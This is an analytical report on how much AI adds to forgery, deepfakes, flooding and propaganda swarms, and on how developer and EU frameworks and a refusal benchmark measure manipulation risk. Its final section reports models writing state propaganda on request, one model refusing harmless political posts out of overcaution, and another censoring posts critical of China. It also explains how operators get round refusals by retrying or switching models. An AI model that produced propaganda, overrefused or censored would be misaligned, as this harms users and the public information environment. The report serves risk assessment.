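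Live impersonation used to take a good mimic. In 2015 two Russian hoaxers convinced Elton John by telephone that he was speaking to Vladimir Putin. AI can now supply the voice to anyone with a few recordings, so a ratio to the historical baseline is almost meaningless, and an assessor should estimate the number of successes directly. Fraud is the obvious source of data because scammers have used deepfakes widely, but fraud figures will overstate the danger to officials. A scammer can call thousands of people and needs to fool only the most gullible, while a forger may need to fool one particular minister, whose staff can hang up and call back on a known number.

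In a crisis, AI would probably help forgers mainly by making them faster. The fastest major Soviet forgery that American officials described took two weeks, and an international crisis may be over in days. An intelligence service without AI would need to have prepared the right document in advance, while one with AI could forge a document in response to that morning's events.

The argument that AI-generated deception could start a nuclear war is mostly theoretical. Stanford FSI's *AI in the information ecosystem and its impact on nuclear escalation*, an essay by the researcher Herbert Lin, sets out three hypothetical scenarios. Salisbury CND's *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, March 23rd 2026* (2026) lists them as Taiwan, a confrontation between the United States and North Korea, and a NATO exercise that sets off a crisis in Europe. In a passage that appears in Genetic Literacy Project's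 *How AI-enabled corruption of the information environment* (2026), Lin writes that synthetic content often influences early assessments and crisis briefings more than traditional intelligence does. If that were already common, there should be some known cases.

Drollette (2026), in *Disinformation as a multiplier of existential threat*, cites as a precedent Russia's false accusation in autumn 2022 that Ukraine was planning to set off a "dirty bomb", which scatters radioactive material. The case is a good example of a dangerous lie but a poor guide to AI uplift, because the Russian government could reach NATO ministers whenever it liked and didn't need a convincing forgery to get their attention. A forger outside government would still have to get a document into an official's briefing. An assessor should therefore assign this threat model a low probability and a very high harm, and report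 the two separately.

Unlike the other kinds of deception, flooding has a threshold. Suppose fact-checkers can examine 20 items a day and an operator sends them 10. If the operator sends 15, they can still check everything, but if it sends 40, 20 go unchecked. The uplift formula misses this jump because it assumes that harm grows in proportion to output. Fact-checkers can limit the harm by starting with the items that are spreading fastest, so that most of the unchecked ones are those that few people saw. The Active Measures Working Group never faced such volumes, so its experience is of little use for predicting what happens beyond the threshold.

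Some flooding may be aimed at AI systems rather than people. According to Quelle and colleagues, the Moscow-based "Pravda" network published over 3.6 million articles on about 150 web domains in 2024, or about 66 a day per domain. Some researchers suspect the aim was to get pro-Kremlin claims into AI training data and chatbot answers. A forger in 1980 had no equivalent target. The closest was a news agency that many papers copied, where an editor read each story.

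A politician caught on tape can dismiss the genuine recording as AI-generated even if nobody in the country has ever made a deepfake. The benefit comes from other people's fakes and from warnings about them, so an estimate made actor by actor will miss it. Politicians could also deny genuine evidence in 1980, but "it's a deepfake" is a better excuse than most of those available then. An experimenter could measure the gain by showing people a genuine recording and comparing how many accept that excuse with how many accept "they quoted me out of context". Some of the journalists whom Daepp and colleagues interviewed wanted a quick way to verify a file's origin. The company Truepic sells a tool for this, which cryptographically attaches certified details to a photograph.

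### The dispute over supply and demand

Sceptics argue that forgers and propagandists were never short of material. Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023), in *Misinformation reloaded?*, held that people who want misinformation can already find plenty, so making more changes little. Peter Carlyon's RAND commentary, *Deepfakes Aren't the Disinformation Threat They're Made Out to Be* (2023), added that ordinary methods were easier. Most false material about the Israel-Hamas war consisted of memes, stories and real footage taken out of context.

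Carlyon's best example is Slovakia's 2023 election. Someone released an AI-made audio clip in which leading politicians seemed to discuss rigging the vote. People quickly identified it as fake, and the politicians it imitated said it hadn't changed the result. One monitoring group flagged 345,000 disinformation posts about the election. Most of the material was therefore ordinary, but the clip didn't necessarily matter less, since one clip can reach more people than thousands of posts. Nobody had data like those Eady and colleagues collected on American Twitter users.

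Other parts of the commentary are out of date. Carlyon cited a fake Tom Cruise video that took months of training, expensive hardware and a skilled actor. A year later, the price of a cloned voice was about $1 a month. Carlyon also cited a test in which 70 per cent of people recognised that a video of Putin was fake, while the best detection software put the chance at 8 per cent. People now do little better than chance at identifying AI-made images, though context still helps. The head of the Taiwan FactCheck Center knew that a video of an American politician endorsing a Taiwanese party was fake because a real endorsement would have been international news.

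Daepp and colleagues, however, argue that analysts have focused too much on deepfakes, which were rare in both elections, and too little on efficiency. They say AI-written material is harder to detect, works in more languages, and is easy to turn into other formats. In Taiwan, mistakes in converting simplified characters to the traditional ones used there were a common sign of a mainland Chinese operation, and AI removes them. They also dispute that distribution is a bottleneck for campaigns with money, which can pay influencers and content farms to spread their material.

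Older cases go some way towards answering this:

- Writing in at least seven languages did not bring Secondary Infektion an audience.
- Operators could buy distribution long before AI, as Doppelganger did. That supports Daepp and colleagues against anyone who thinks distribution is impossible to get. But AI doesn't lower an influencer's fee, so it also supports the sceptics' view that distribution is where the money goes.
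- Language errors mattered more for identifying the forger than for recognising the forgery. Taiwan is an exception, because a wrong character there raises both suspicions at once.

Daepp and colleagues also overstate one piece of evidence. They write that people are significantly more likely to take AI-reworded posts than copy-pasted ones as a sign of real consensus, but in the experiment they cite, by Dash and colleagues, the difference was small enough to be chance. The interviews by Daepp and colleagues are good evidence that operators find AI useful, but the team didn't interview anyone working for a foreign state or measure whether audiences changed their minds.

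Both sides may be right about different targets. The sceptics' argument about demand concerns the public, which has limited attention and plenty to read. It hardly applies to an official who receives one forged letter through a trusted channel, because an official doesn't have to want misinformation to act on it.

### Propaganda on ordinary hardware, and networks of AI agents

*AI Propaganda factories with language models* (Olejnik, 2025) tested whether a small operator could run a propaganda operation entirely locally. It used four models small enough for good consumer hardware and eight invented personas, such as an aggressive, sarcastic far-right one. With each model, each persona replied to 180 discussions from a Reddit forum, once directly and once in answer to a winning argument, for a total of 11,520 replies. Persona design affected the replies more than model choice did, and the replies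 were more extreme when the personas argued back.

Another local model graded all the replies, with no human raters. It was a version of one of the four models under test, so the grading wasn't fully independent. Olejnik didn't test persuasion either. The results show that fabrication and routine quality control can run without staff or an AI company's permission, which supports assuming a large saving on fabrication in the uplift formula. They don't cover delivery. Olejnik also found that the personas were unusually consistent, which might help defenders spot them.

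The next step would be a network of such personas that plans and adapts by itself. In *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026) define a malicious swarm as many AI agents that keep lasting identities, coordinate, divide up tasks and adjust to what works. As of October 2026, they had found no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms were running influence operations at scale. They expect mixed operations to come first, with people supplying local knowledge and credibility while AI supplies volume and translation.

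The Internet Research Agency worked much like an AI swarm, but with human operators, and Eady and colleagues found no meaningful link between its tweets and changes in views or votes. If an AI swarm did only what that agency did, at a hundredth of the cost, the best guess is that it would have a similarly small effect on each person it reached. But a swarm could also hold long private conversations with thousands of people, which no troll farm could afford. The chatbots that changed views in experiments were talking to volunteers. No historical case shows how many strangers would talk to a chatbot that contacted them uninvited, or what would happen if they did, so the second group's worry stands on this point.

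Schroeder and colleagues apply the idea to Mali and Ethiopia, where a swarm would reach a limited audience at first. In 2025 about 36 per cent of people in the International Telecommunication Union's Africa region used the internet, compared with 74 per cent worldwide, and radio was the most widely used source of news in 38 African countries surveyed. But the people online include journalists, officials and others whose posts feed radio talk shows. They could mistake a swarm's invented consensus for public opinion and repeat it on air. Soviet forgeries also passed from one careless editor to many listeners, so only the first step would be new. A documented case in which invented online opinion changed what a newsroom broadcast, or what a ministry did, would be strong evidence for this threat model.

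### How developers and regulators set the threshold

| Document | How it treats manipulation | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Leaves persuasion out; usage rules and misuse investigations cover it | Tools available in about 2021, for the risks it tracks |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 | Names it as a systemic risk but sets no levels | None for manipulation |
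| Google, Frontier Safety Framework 3.1, April 2026 | Sets one exploratory threshold | A world without generative AI, with no figures |
| EU Code of Practice, 2025 | Requires companies that sign to assess it | None in its list of required steps |

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from 2023, tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks and weapons. It defined the highest level of persuasion risk as a model that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. OpenAI dropped the category in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), arguing that many of the problems need society-wide solutions. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* quotes the old definition and criticises its removal. A RAND Europe researcher told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now treat persuasion as a broader social and regulatory issue.

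Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI tracks a risk only if it meets five criteria. One sets a baseline by requiring the harm to be "net new", meaning that nobody could cause it with the tools of about 2021 at that scale, by that actor or for that cost. AI propaganda might well meet this criterion on cost alone. OpenAI doesn't say which criterion persuasion fails, but its explanation points to severity, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Few forgeries have caused harm near that scale, but one that helped to start a war could. Excluding persuasion is therefore easier to defend for troll farms than for private deception in a crisis.

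OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet EU and Californian rules, explicitly includes influence operations in its definition of harmful manipulation. It says that monitoring after release is often a better response than testing a model beforehand. OpenAI found its known cases through monitoring, but it can't monitor the operators of CopyCop, who apparently ran models on their own machines. For biological and chemical weapons, the framework compares a model's help with unlimited access to 2021 tools. Nothing in it rules out the same comparison for forged letters.

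Google DeepMind introduced its manipulation threshold in September 2025, and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) still calls it exploratory. A model reaches the threshold if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, causing additional harm on a severe scale. A footnote defines "additional" as relative to a baseline without generative AI, the comparison a forgery estimate needs. But the change must happen through interactions with the model. A minister who reads a forged letter never interacts with the model that drafted it, so the threshold fits persuasive chatbots much better than forgery.

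Google also uses a second baseline. When deciding whether to release a model that has reached a threshold, it considers whether similar models are already public, in which case the added risk is probably low. Like NTIA's baseline, this one rises with each new model.

Google DeepMind (2026) has begun to collect the evidence its definition calls for. It randomly assigned people to a non-AI baseline or to one of two kinds of AI steering, then measured their attitudes and behaviour. The non-AI group is a sound control, but comparing AI with a skilled human manipulator would be a more demanding test and a better way to estimate what a state service would gain from AI.

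The Code of Practice is a voluntary way for companies to comply with the EU's AI Act, and one chapter covers the most advanced models. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, companies must always assess four risks, including harmful manipulation. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) adds that they must write scenarios for each risk. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they must identify and analyse the risks, decide whether they are acceptable and, if not, reduce and reassess them. None of these steps requires an estimate of what would happen without AI. For risks with poor data, companies must take account of where models are heading. A company could easily include the history of forgery in its scenarios, but it could also comply without doing so.

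### What a refusal test measures

In InfoOps Bench, Quelle and colleagues asked models to write posts supporting state propaganda. They gave each model every claim in four forms, from a plain request for a social media post to a story that casts the model as a news influencer. They tested only in English, so the results probably understate how often models would comply in other languages.

A model can score low on compliance for several reasons. Quelle and colleagues also asked the models to write about harmless facts, such as France hosting the 2024 Olympics. Claude Haiku 4.5 complied with 9 per cent of the propaganda requests but only 70 per cent of the harmless ones, so some of its refusals come from general caution about politics. Ministral 14B complied with 91 per cent of the propaganda requests and 96 per cent of the harmless ones, so it treated the two almost alike. DeepSeek V4 Flash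 wrote 96 per cent of the harmless posts but only 18 per cent of the accurate posts critical of China, which is censorship rather than protection against propaganda.

Refusals are also a small obstacle for an operator. If Haiku refused at random, an operator would need about 11 requests for each usable post, at a total price well under a cent. In practice, Haiku probably refuses some claims every time, and repeated requests may get an account banned, but the operator can switch to Ministral. Refusal rates therefore matter mainly for people who are tied to one company's model or don't know about the others, which describes some individuals and very few states.

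Quelle and colleagues say that they measure a model's willingness to help, not its effect on beliefs or on how far a claim spreads. Their study also has no baseline. State-linked outlets had already published the claims, so their staff had something to post without the model. To estimate uplift, a researcher could give paid writers the same claims, with half using a current model and half using only the tools of 2021. Comparing how long each group took and how many readers in a consenting panel believed the posts would give two of the numbers an assessor needs. Finding out how many people would see those posts would require a separate study.
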